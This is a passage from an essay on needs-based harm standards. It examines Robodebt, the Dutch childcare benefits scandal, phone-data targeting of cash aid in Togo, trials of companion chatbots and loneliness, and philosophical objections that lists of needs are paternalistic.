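3. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, it recorded a debt.

A waitress might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefit in the other half, when she earns nothing. Her employer would report $13,000 for the year. The system would divide this by 26 and count $500 as her income for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a rule invented for simplicity), the system would calculate that she owed $200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600. A 10 percent penalty would bring this to $2,860, although she had declared everything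 correctly.

The inquiry, a royal commission, found that a pilot had already shown the problem. If the full scheme produced the same results, 60 percent of its planned interventions would create debts that were probably inaccurate. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

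The scheme looks bad compared with any plausible default. By law, entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. Previously, the department's compliance officers looked at the file, could ask employers for details, and averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. They handled around 20,000 files a year, while the first version of Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Even if the officers had made mistakes as often as the computer, they would have made far fewer.

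A needs standard captures part of this well. The department deducted money from people's current benefits if they didn't agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, so someone who depended on those payments could lose food over a supposed debt from five years earlier. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result. The commission also knew of people who had killed themselves after the department raised alleged debts against them. Death is the gravest loss on any list of needs. To use the formula to attribute a particular death to the scheme, though, someone would have to estimate the chance that the person would have lived without the debt notice, and the department's records aren't enough to do that.

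The standard would not count it as a harm that people had to prove their innocence with payslips from years before. It would also leave out most of what the commission meant when it found that the scheme made many people "feel like criminals". A recipient who paid a false debt out of savings, without going short of anything, would not count as harmed.

The compensation also shows how a standard based on needs differs from one based on money. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a settlement that gives about 125,000 claimants $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. A refund with interest can undo most of the harm if harm is measured as lost money. But a payment in 2026 can't make up for meals someone missed in 2017, though it may prevent hunger now. The government also plans to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims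 to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the compensation could reduce the regular payments of people still on benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it. When the model flagged an application, the authorities suspended the parent's benefits and opened an investigation. A civil servant then reviewed the case by hand but had no information about why the model had flagged it.

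What happened next depended on the rules for recovering money. A parent who had forgotten a signature, or paid their share of the childcare costs late, could have to repay large sums at once. The tax authorities were also expected to cover the cost of fighting fraud from the money they seized, which gave them a reason to seize as much as they could. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

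A needs standard captures these losses better than it captures most of what happened in Michigan, because eviction leaves a family without secure housing regardless of what anyone thinks of the accusation. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a Politico article copied by Against Child Trafficking, describes a student with three small children who got a bill for over €100,000. The affair took up nine years of her life. She had depression and burnout, and at times her son went to school with a hole in his shoe.

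Measuring how much of this harm the model caused is much harder. If the authorities had instead drawn the same number of files at random, 1 percent of the total, a family that lost its home after the model flagged it would have had a 99 percent chance of not being picked. The formula therefore attributes nearly all of the family's loss to the model. But random selection under the same recovery rules might have ruined almost as many other families. If the authorities had kept the model but changed the rules so that a parent who forgot a signature simply had to sign the form, the family would have kept its home, so the formula also attributes the whole loss to the rules. The two results add up to almost 200 percent because either change would have saved the family, so a regulator can't use the formula to set the size of a fine.

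The scandal had other causes too. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe studied the tax administration with methods that engineers use to analyse accidents. They found a feedback loop involving a list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Anyone on the list got extra scrutiny, which made a finding of fraud more likely, and until 2019 the authorities used data from the list to train and test risk models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Debt collectors also thought a checkbox meant proven fraud, when it meant the case needed further assessment, and so refused those parents a personal repayment plan. Amnesty International is careful not to attribute every harm in the scandal to the model, and that seems right.

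The discrimination is the clearest harm that a needs standard leaves out. If the model flagged a Moroccan father because of his nationality, and a civil servant cleared him the next day before any payment stopped, he would have lost nothing on the list of needs. Yet the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, according to BTW Media. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and this secrecy would count as a harm under the standard only if an answer would have restored their money sooner.

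### Phone data and cash in Togo

The Novissi programme in Togo used machine learning to give money to people who were not already entitled to it. The government launched it in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns stopped many people from working, and paid roughly $10 every two weeks by mobile phone. At first it paid informal workers around the capital. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, but it had no register of who was poor and only enough money for 29 percent of the people there.

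Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed with the government. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the poorest cantons. They then surveyed several thousand phone subscribers about their living conditions, matched the answers to records of their phone use, and trained a model to predict wealth from the records. The programme paid subscribers with the lowest predicted wealth.

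Aiken and colleagues tested the method by comparing it with other ways of choosing recipients. The table gives each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 percent it would have missed.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
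| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

A proxy means test predicts what a household consumes from facts that are easier to check, such as what it owns. The last three methods would have required a national register that Togo didn't have. The figures for the 100 cantons also use a proxy means test to determine who is poor. That test explains only about 48 percent of the differences in consumption, so some households counted as errors may have been classified correctly.

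Whether the model harmed or helped the poor depends on what it is compared with. Of every 1,000 of the poorest people in the 100 cantons, the model pays 470 and misses 530. It helps those 470 and harms nobody compared with no programme, but it leaves the other 530 without a payment they would have received under perfect targeting, which the budget would have covered. Across the whole country, the model does better than choosing by prefecture but worse than a proxy means test, which would miss 370 in every 1,000 compared with the model's 500.

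The comparison with paying everyone in the poorest cantons resembles treatment 2. That rule misses 670 of the 1,000, so the model reaches 140 more people. But the simpler rule may have paid some of the people the model misses. If the errors of the two methods are unrelated, about 175 people lose a payment because of the model and 315 gain one. Based on the error rates alone, the number who lose a payment could be anywhere from zero to 330.

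An agency can find out who lost a payment under a new selection rule by running the old and new rules on the same list of people and comparing the names. A drug trial can't make this comparison, because each patient gets only one treatment. The test counts the people who lost a payment, but not those who went hungry as a result, since some would have had help from relatives and others would have gone hungry even with the $10. Regulators could require the same test of any benefits system before an agency uses it. In Australia, this would have meant taking a sample of old files that officers had already investigated and checking whether averaging produced the same debts.

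The model was also only one of the obstacles between poor people and the money. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these obstacles were independent of the model's errors, only about 14 in 100 of the poorest people would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). In rural areas, 33 percent of women had a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude poor women than poor men, but their test left out women who never got a score because they had no phone. If a regulator compared the program with in-person registration, it might attribute more missed payments to the phone requirement than to the machine learning.

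A needs standard would count the food people went without, if someone measured it, but not the use of their phone records or the difficulty of contesting a score that depends in a complicated way on how they make calls.

The result can also change while the software stays the same. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the model's precision dropped by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as it had gained over choosing by area. An agency that kept using the 2020 model would have to repeat the comparison in 2022 to know whether it was still reaching more poor people than it would by choosing the poorest cantons.

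## Whether a chatbot can meet the need for company

A lack of company is harder to measure than missed payments or missed meals. Doyal and Gough include significant primary relationships among their intermediate needs, Braybrooke lists companionship, and Nussbaum lists affiliation. None of them considers whether the other party could be a machine. Many people now talk to chatbots for company, using general assistants such as ChatGPT or apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer artificial friends and partners.

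In Doyal and Gough's theory, relationships matter because they support health and autonomy, so a chatbot that supported both would meet the need, and researchers can test whether it does. No test result would be enough if a relationship requires two parties who know and care about each other. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people don't get a sense of being known by another person from a chatbot because "in the end, there's nothing there". That may be right, but a harm standard works better if it looks at effects, because a regulator who required mutual knowledge and care would have to say that a chatbot hadn't met a lonely woman's need even if it had kept her healthy and active for years.

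### Max-Neef's five kinds of satisfier

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef developed a way to describe satisfiers (means of meeting needs) that disappoint. *Development and Human Needs*, which he wrote with Elizalde and Hopenhayn, lists nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. It describes these as the same in every culture and ranks only subsistence above the others. Company belongs mostly under affection. The examples of satisfiers for that need include friendships and family, as well as things a person does for others, such as sharing and taking care of them.

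A satisfier, meaning something used to meet a need, can fail to meet the need it is meant for, and it can also affect other needs. Max-Neef and colleagues distinguish five kinds of satisfier, and showing that a companion chatbot belongs to a given kind would take different evidence for each.

| Kind | Effect on needs | Example from the book | Evidence that would place a chatbot here |
|---|---|---|---|
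| Violator | Destroys the chance of meeting its own need and impairs others; always imposed | Censorship, for protection | A care home replaces visits with a chatbot, and residents become lonelier and more cut off |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense that the need is met; usually promoted by persuasion | Status symbols, for identity | Users say they have enough company, but they have nobody to rely on and their health suffers |
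| Inhibiting | Oversatisfies one need, so that others go unmet | Commercial television, for leisure | Users feel less lonely for months but drop out of clubs and friendships |
| Singular | Meets one need and leaves others alone | Gifts, for affection | Loneliness falls and stays down, and contact with people doesn't change |
| Synergic | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding, for subsistence | Loneliness falls and users see more people |

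The same app could be a different kind of satisfier for different users. The definitions also leave much to judgment. Max-Neef and colleagues class prostitution as a pseudo-satisfier of affection and gifts as a singular satisfier of it, but they don't explain how to tell a false sense of satisfaction from a real one.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after one session. Talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. People who felt heard by the chatbot benefited most, and feeling heard seemed to matter more than how well the chatbot managed the conversation.

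One would expect both a singular satisfier and a pseudo-satisfier to bring relief straight after a conversation, so it matters whether the relief lasts. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a student they didn't know, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but had no more effect on their loneliness.

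The comparison slightly favoured the human partners. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the paired students met briefly in person before they started, and that most participants weren't very lonely at the start. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end, but that is a real advantage of people over chatbots, not a flaw in the experiment.

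Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that they missed having the chance to give something back, which fits the idea that taking care of someone is itself a satisfier of affection. Sam wasn't a pseudo-satisfier for these students either, because they said they were as lonely as before and so had no false sense that their need was met.

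*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar trial by Guingrich and Graziano, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companion apps are addictive by nature.

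In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They detected no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether using one is better than not using one. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the result may not apply to someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot.

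### A trial that took chatbots away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), which would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

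Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent used it mostly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had replaced small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. If so, it was an inhibiting satisfier, because it helped meet the need for understanding but made the need for affection somewhat harder to meet.

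The effect on loneliness is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 86 percent finished, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group. The researchers had recruited only enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it may not have joined.

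Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies over similar periods also found little change. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one.

Applying a needs standard would also require knowing how many people the change moved across the threshold for deprivation. Suppose 10 percent of users are lonely enough to count as deprived. If everyone's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about 8.4 percent would still be deprived, which is 16 fewer people in every 1,000. That would be a lot of people in a country where most adults use AI. But the average could also have fallen because moderately lonely people became less lonely while the loneliest stayed the same.

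### Why heavy users are lonelier

The more alarming findings are mostly correlations with heavy use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the number of minutes, so this result is a correlation. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year and also linked chatbot use to loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

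*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients implies that someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with others, a tiny difference.

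Even that small link may not be an effect of the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. A woman whose closest friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move. The people who answered the second survey may also differ from the 63 percent who didn't.

### Feeling less lonely but seeing fewer people

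Suppose a retired man who lives alone starts talking to a companion app every evening. After six months he feels less lonely, but he has stopped going to his Thursday card game. Participants in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial ended it, on average, slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, so something similar may have happened to them on a small scale. But the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

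Under a needs standard, losing the card game is a grave harm to the driver only if it leaves a need unmet. His need for company is probably still met if he sees his daughter on Sundays and a neighbour most mornings, but it may not be if the card players were the only people he saw. The app is responsible for the loss only if the game would have continued without it.

His feelings can't settle the matter, partly because friends meet several needs at once. The card players might notice that he looks ill, drive him to hospital or tell him about a part-time job. In Max-Neef's terms, they contribute to protection and participation as well as affection. Even if an app fully replaced their conversation, it couldn't drive him to hospital.

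### When the user and the measure disagree

De Freitas and colleagues define loneliness as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. The driver could become less lonely by having more company or by wanting less of it. A basic need is something he must have regardless of what he wants, so under a needs standard, a lower loneliness score doesn't prove that the need is met.

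Measures of contact have their own faults. A count of hours spent with people gives an evening with a bullying brother the same weight as an evening with a friend, and the driver knows better than any researcher which of his relationships matter. In many of these studies, the measure of contact is also self-reported. Zhao and colleagues could check some self-reports against records, and the two didn't match well. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in time was not significant.

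Max-Neef and colleagues would let a community decide. In their workshops, about fifty people discuss which satisfiers, or ways of meeting needs, damage their society until they agree. A town could use this method to decide whether to put companion chatbots in its day centres. The method is less suitable for judging whether one man's evenings with a chatbot meet his need for company, especially if his neighbours dislike chatbots.

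It seems best to accept the driver's word on how he feels, and to treat it as good but not conclusive evidence about whether he has the relationships he needs. If he says he is fine but hasn't spoken to another person for a month, that should count as an unmet need under the standard. Whether anyone should act on that against his wishes is a separate question.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

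For people who already have friends and family, the trials suggest that chatbots neither do grave harm nor meet the need for company. A companion chatbot can improve their mood for an evening, but the two- and three-week trials found no lasting fall in loneliness. Heavy use of general assistants may somewhat reduce their contact with other people, though one trial with a small effect isn't enough to establish that. Even if it does, most of these users would probably stay well above any threshold for company.

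Isolated older people might benefit more. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found an average fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations. That would be a large benefit, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials can't show whether the devices reduce loneliness or increase it. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of a smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later, but this is again a correlation.

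The most hopeful case is one in which a device connected someone with another person. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave smart speakers to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more among those whose device had a screen. One man used his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. For him the device was a synergic satisfier, though the benefit came mostly from his niece.

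The evidence is most worrying for isolated people who rely heavily on companion apps. *Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes another paper led by Zhang, in which the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), also from SmarterArticles, reports that researchers in Singapore argue companions could widen social inequality by leaving those who most need human support the most exposed. But people with few friends and low well-being also have the most reason to confide in a chatbot. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and displacement as documented in some groups but not yet measured as causal effects across a population.

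A regulator therefore has grounds to require the companies to study their most isolated users, but not to record a particular user's isolation as a harm the app caused. A better trial would randomly assign isolated users either to keep their companion chatbot or to give it up, and follow them for a year. Taking away someone's only company could leave a need unmet, so the researchers would have to offer something in its place, such as daily texts with another person.

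## The objection that needs lists are paternalistic

A retired man may be happy with his companion app, but his need for company could still count as unmet under a needs standard. He could reasonably ask who decided that. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's good, and critics have often accused theories of need of encouraging it.

The accusation of paternalism combines three complaints: outsiders write the list of needs, decide what satisfies each need, and enforce the list against people's choices. Suppose the government compensates the mother for her seven weeks without food payments. It treats the hunger as grave and the letter accusing her of fraud as minor, although she minds the letter more, so she can complain about who wrote the list. It pays her in vouchers for fresh vegetables when she would rather buy rice and cooking oil, so she can complain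 about who decided what meets her need for food. It also makes her attend a nutrition course to get the vouchers, so she can complain about enforcement. Even if the government cancelled the course and paid her in cash, she would still have her complaint about the list.

### Griffin's scholars

The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or some exercise equipment. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that the equipment counts as a need because it would improve their health, while the library is only an informed desire because it serves aims specific to scholars. If needs always came first, whoever was paying would have to provide the equipment. Griffin finds this odd, because the scholars value the library more and their well-being is at issue.

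This is a good argument against ranking every need above every desire, but a weaker one against a standard with thresholds. If the scholars are already healthy enough for ordinary life, their need for exercise is met, and nothing on the list counts against the library. The example challenges a threshold standard only if the scholars are unhealthy, with, say, a third of them heading for heart disease. Griffin could still reply that the decision is theirs, and this seems right if they all agree. But if seven out of ten vote for the library, the majority's choice leaves the other three without equipment they may need.

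### Experts in other people's needs

In 1963, Kenneth Minogue raised the political objection that the obligations needs appear to create can justify expanding government indefinitely at the expense of individual freedom. He traced the danger to a difference between needs and desires. Each person is usually the best judge of what they desire, but people can need things without knowing it, so experts can claim to judge their needs for them. This is easiest with children, because adults don't have to take a child's wishes at face value, and Minogue thought that planners had come to treat inexperienced voters in much the same way.

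He also objected to the common inference that if one thing is necessary for another, it is more important. Musicians can't play if they starve, but that doesn't make food more important than music. A starving community whose only available food is under a religious taboo might even decide that the taboo matters more.

Antony Flew's objection, like Barry's, starts from the idea that every claim of need depends on some further aim. According to McLeod's *Knowledge of Need* (2011), Flew took claims of need to be hypothetical imperatives, or instructions with an "if" attached. "You need exercise" would be short for something like "if you want to live longer, exercise", and wouldn't apply to a scholar who would rather read. On this view, an official who leaves out the "if" chooses the scholar's aim without asking. This account doesn't fit plants, which need water but can't follow instructions.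 But the political worry doesn't depend on the account, because the fact that someone needs food doesn't settle whether anyone else may make them eat.

Doyal concedes that self-proclaimed authorities have traditionally used the word "need" to justify their power, sometimes with outrageous results. This history is a reason to be careful about who gets to use a list, but it doesn't show that people have no needs in common.

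Flew (1993), in *'Social Justice' Isn't Any Kind of Justice*, accepts that the state has an important duty to guarantee the poorest a minimum standard of life, but denies that justice requires it to equalise incomes. One of his reasons is that most wealth already belongs to someone, so a government can't share it out as if it were a common windfall. On this view, a harm standard is easier to accept than a large welfare programme. If a family goes hungry because software wrongly stopped a payment that the law had already granted, recording their hunger as a harm doesn't redistribute anything.

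### Whether people can feel their own needs

McLeod thinks it is false that people know their own needs by feeling them, but sees why opponents of paternalism would like it to be true. Each person would then be the best authority on what they need, and could resist the experts on that basis. A man called Al might feel thirsty only because of his medicine, and not need a drink. Someone with a stomach injury might have a strong urge to drink but need to avoid drinking. Needs can also exist without any feelings, since trees need water.

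McLeod thinks needs are like diseases in that they have signs and symptoms. People infer a need from these or learn of it from someone else. A woman with a recurring pain in her knee can tell from it that something is wrong, but not whether she needs a painkiller, an operation or some exercises.

This seems right, and it explains why the retired man's word about his company isn't conclusive. But the argument also weakens the expert's position. If nobody perceives needs directly, a doctor has to infer them too, from what happened to other patients and what this patient reports. Al knows that he took the medicine, while a passer-by who offers him water doesn't. McLeod accepts that in everyday cases the person speaking is normally a better authority than the person listening. A chatbot is usually in a worse position than the passer-by, because it can't see Al and knows only what he types, so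 it has good reason to ask him questions before telling him what he needs.

McLeod also separates having a need from satisfying it. Someone who is fasting or on hunger strike still needs food but can choose not to eat. Likewise, a surgeon who proves that a patient needs an operation has not shown that anyone may operate without consent. Better knowledge of needs can improve the list and the choice of how to meet them, but it can't justify forcing people to meet them.

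### Giving people a say

The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that the people concerned can help define their needs. Gough explains that he and Doyal want the people whose needs are under discussion to add what they know from experience to what experts have established. One way to do this is through focus groups, which they considered for assessing disability and poverty. A nutritionist can work out how many calories the mother's children need, but the mother knows the only shop that accepts her benefit card is an hour away by bus.

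This largely answers the complaint about satisfiers. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who writes the list, because Doyal and Gough allow no compromise on the general character of basic needs. A focus group could change how a council provides housing, but it couldn't vote to remove health or autonomy from the list. Doyal and Gough have a good reason for this restriction, since a majority might otherwise decide that women don't need an education.

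Lawrence Hamilton leaves more to politics. Hamilton, in *Human Needs and Political Judgment*, argues that needs have a history that experts can easily miss. When people start to want cars, governments build motorways and spend less on public transport, and eventually people really do need a car to get around. An expert who arrived at the end of this process might put cars on the list, when the residents would rather have their trains back. Hamilton proposes three procedures for deciding such questions:

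- Every year, citizens assess their needs in district assemblies, and municipal representatives chosen by lot decide how to respond.
- Each district assembly elects a counsellor for two years to advise the national legislature. Counsellors can't belong to a party, or hold municipal or national office within five years of their term.
- Every ten years, citizens spend a month reviewing the country's policies and institutions, and then vote on changes to the constitution.

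Hamilton gives each individual the final word on their own true interests, roughly the needs they recognise after thinking them over with other people. But he expects citizens to go on disagreeing, so he also gives a coercive state the authority to settle disputes, with priority for vital needs such as water and shelter. These two ideas are consistent only if the individual has the final word on what to believe and the state on what to do. If the majority prefers a road, a woman who still thinks her district needed a clinic will get the road. Having a say in the decision is worth something, but she may still feel that the majority is overriding her judgment of her needs, much as the outsiders it replaced did.

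An AI company that releases new models every few months can't wait for a vote held once a decade. Before a benefits agency buys matching software, it could take a smaller step, such as asking a panel of recipients how many missed payments count as serious and what help they would want after a mistake.

### Protecting the option

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, answers this objection by guaranteeing people opportunities that they "may or may not exercise in action: the choice is theirs". By this standard, a system would harm people when it takes away their ability to meet a need, so the neighbour who skipped dinner for a religious fast wouldn't count as harmed.

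This is the best reply to the complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who writes the list. Nussbaum admits that her list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, and claims only that aiming at opportunities avoids the problem "to some extent". Gough summarises another of her replies, which is that many traditional value systems are themselves paternalistic, and that anyone who objects to overriding people's choices already accepts one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. This works against a critic who rejects all universal values, but not against one who accepts this value and asks why they should also accept the rest of Nussbaum's list.

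Doyal and Gough could give a similar reply. Autonomy is one of their two basic needs, so overriding someone's choice could count as depriving them of a need. But if the standard counts only losses that take someone below a threshold, this reply does very little to protect choices. If a clinic forces a man to eat one meal, he can still form plans and act on them the next morning, so he stays above any reasonable minimum of autonomy. The standard would need a separate rule that people may refuse what they need.

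### When deprivation lowers what people ask for

Relying on what people say they want can miss deprivations they have grown used to. Nussbaum spoke to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before the government ran a programme to raise awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about this. Afterwards they were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have come to want less because they can get less. If satisfaction were the measure, the programme would seem to have made the women worse off. A needs standard would count the lack of clean water as a deprivation both before and after the programme.

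Low expectations could also mislead an agency that judges its software by complaints. Suppose the software wrongly cuts off 1,000 families in each of two districts. In the first district 300 families complain, but only 30 do in the second, where people stopped expecting anything from the agency long ago. The agency would conclude that the software works ten times better in the second district.

However, someone who is sure of their list can use adaptive preferences to dismiss any disagreement. If the retired man says that he has enough company, they can reply that he has got used to being alone, and then nothing he says could count in his favour. It is also possible that the women wanted clean water all along and stayed silent because they saw no point in asking. In that case their preferences had not adapted, and the mistake was to infer them from the lack of protest.

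Often the best way to find out is to offer people the thing they are missing. If the village gets a clean tap and the women use it, nobody has overruled them. If they keep walking to the old well, somebody should ask why, because the tap may be broken or in a place where they don't feel safe. The retired man's daughter could offer to drive him to his card game, which would give him a real choice even if he says no.

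Adaptive preferences are also a problem for giving people a say. Gough asks how Nussbaum can rely on discussions with women's groups if hardship has shaped what the women want. The same question applies to his own focus groups and to Hamilton's assemblies. Hamilton answers that people judge their interests well only when their vital needs are already met, along with agency needs such as freedom, recognition and creative expression. That is plausible, but it means someone has to decide what those needs are and start meeting them before the deliberation can be trusted.

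### What ordinary speakers mean by basic needs

Complaints about who writes the list would be much weaker if nearly everyone already agreed with it. In *Broad, subjective, relative*, Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023) tested how far ordinary people share philosophers' idea of a basic need. They ran three preregistered studies with native English speakers in Britain and the United States, whose average age was about 30.

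In one study, 149 people read short cases in which something lacked a feature that philosophers attribute to basic needs, and rated whether it could still be a basic need. In another, 314 people chose between pairs of opposing statements. For half of them, the statements were about what basic needs could or must be like, and the table shows the percentages for this half.

| Claim about basic needs | Average rating, from −3 (reject) to +3 (endorse) | Share choosing it |
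|---|---|---|
| People can be mistaken about them | +0.68 | 90% |
| They are more than wants | +0.48 | 81% |
| Meeting them must help people flourish | +0.31 | 54% |
| Lacking them must cause serious harm | −0.13 | 43% |
| They don't depend on what the person believes | −0.34 | 17% |
| They are the same for everyone in a culture | −1.36 | 15% |
| They are the same in every culture | −1.54 | 12% |

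The remaining study asked 93 people to explain basic needs in their own words. Survival was mentioned by 67 of them and flourishing by 31, but only seven mentioned avoiding harm and two mentioned autonomy.

These results are awkward for philosophers who recommend needs as a concept everybody already understands. Most participants rejected the two claims that theorists care about most, that basic needs are universal and that they don't depend on what anyone believes. But the percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because someone who thinks that everyone needs food but only some societies need schools would have to choose the statement that basic needs could differ between cultures. Participants might also have confused needs with satisfiers such as rice or bread, but when the researchers asked what they had in mind, most who answered mentioned needs such as food, water and shelter.

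People agree much more about the most obvious examples. In an earlier study by Pölzler and Hannikainen, 95 people listed whatever needs came to mind. All named food, 84 named water and 69 named shelter, but only 22 named companionship and 14 education. People also recognised typical needs faster than unusual ones, which suggests that they may compare things with familiar examples instead of applying a definition. A regulator could therefore claim broad support, at least among English speakers, for treating seven weeks without enough food as an unmet basic need, but would find it harder to claim the same support for the retired man's evenings alone.

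Pölzler and Hannikainen also found that people with higher incomes had narrower ideas of what counts as a basic need. If the same is true of the well-paid experts who usually write lists, they may leave out things that poorer people would include.

Participants' beliefs that people can be wrong about their needs and that their needs depend on what they believe seem contradictory. Pölzler and colleagues suggest that participants may have held each view only in part. The combination makes reasonable sense as an attitude to paternalism. A friend may tell you that you are wrong about what you need, but shouldn't decide the matter without you.

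People are also willing to pay to meet other people's needs. Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026) ran five experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia, using games in which one person decides how to divide money. A substantial share of participants gave up some of their own income so that others could meet their basic needs. This is some evidence that the public supports protecting people from deprivation, but it doesn't show that people want to be overruled for their own good.

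### A fast, a climb and a bank transfer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to plan a 21-day water-only religious fast. He will need food on each of those days. A list of needs can help the chatbot recognise what is at stake and what he should know, including that such a fast can kill him, that it is especially dangerous if he takes insulin, and that he could also die if he starts eating normally again too quickly. But the chatbot can't use the list to judge whether the fast is worth the risk to him. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, consent reduces the weight of a harm, and that seems right here.

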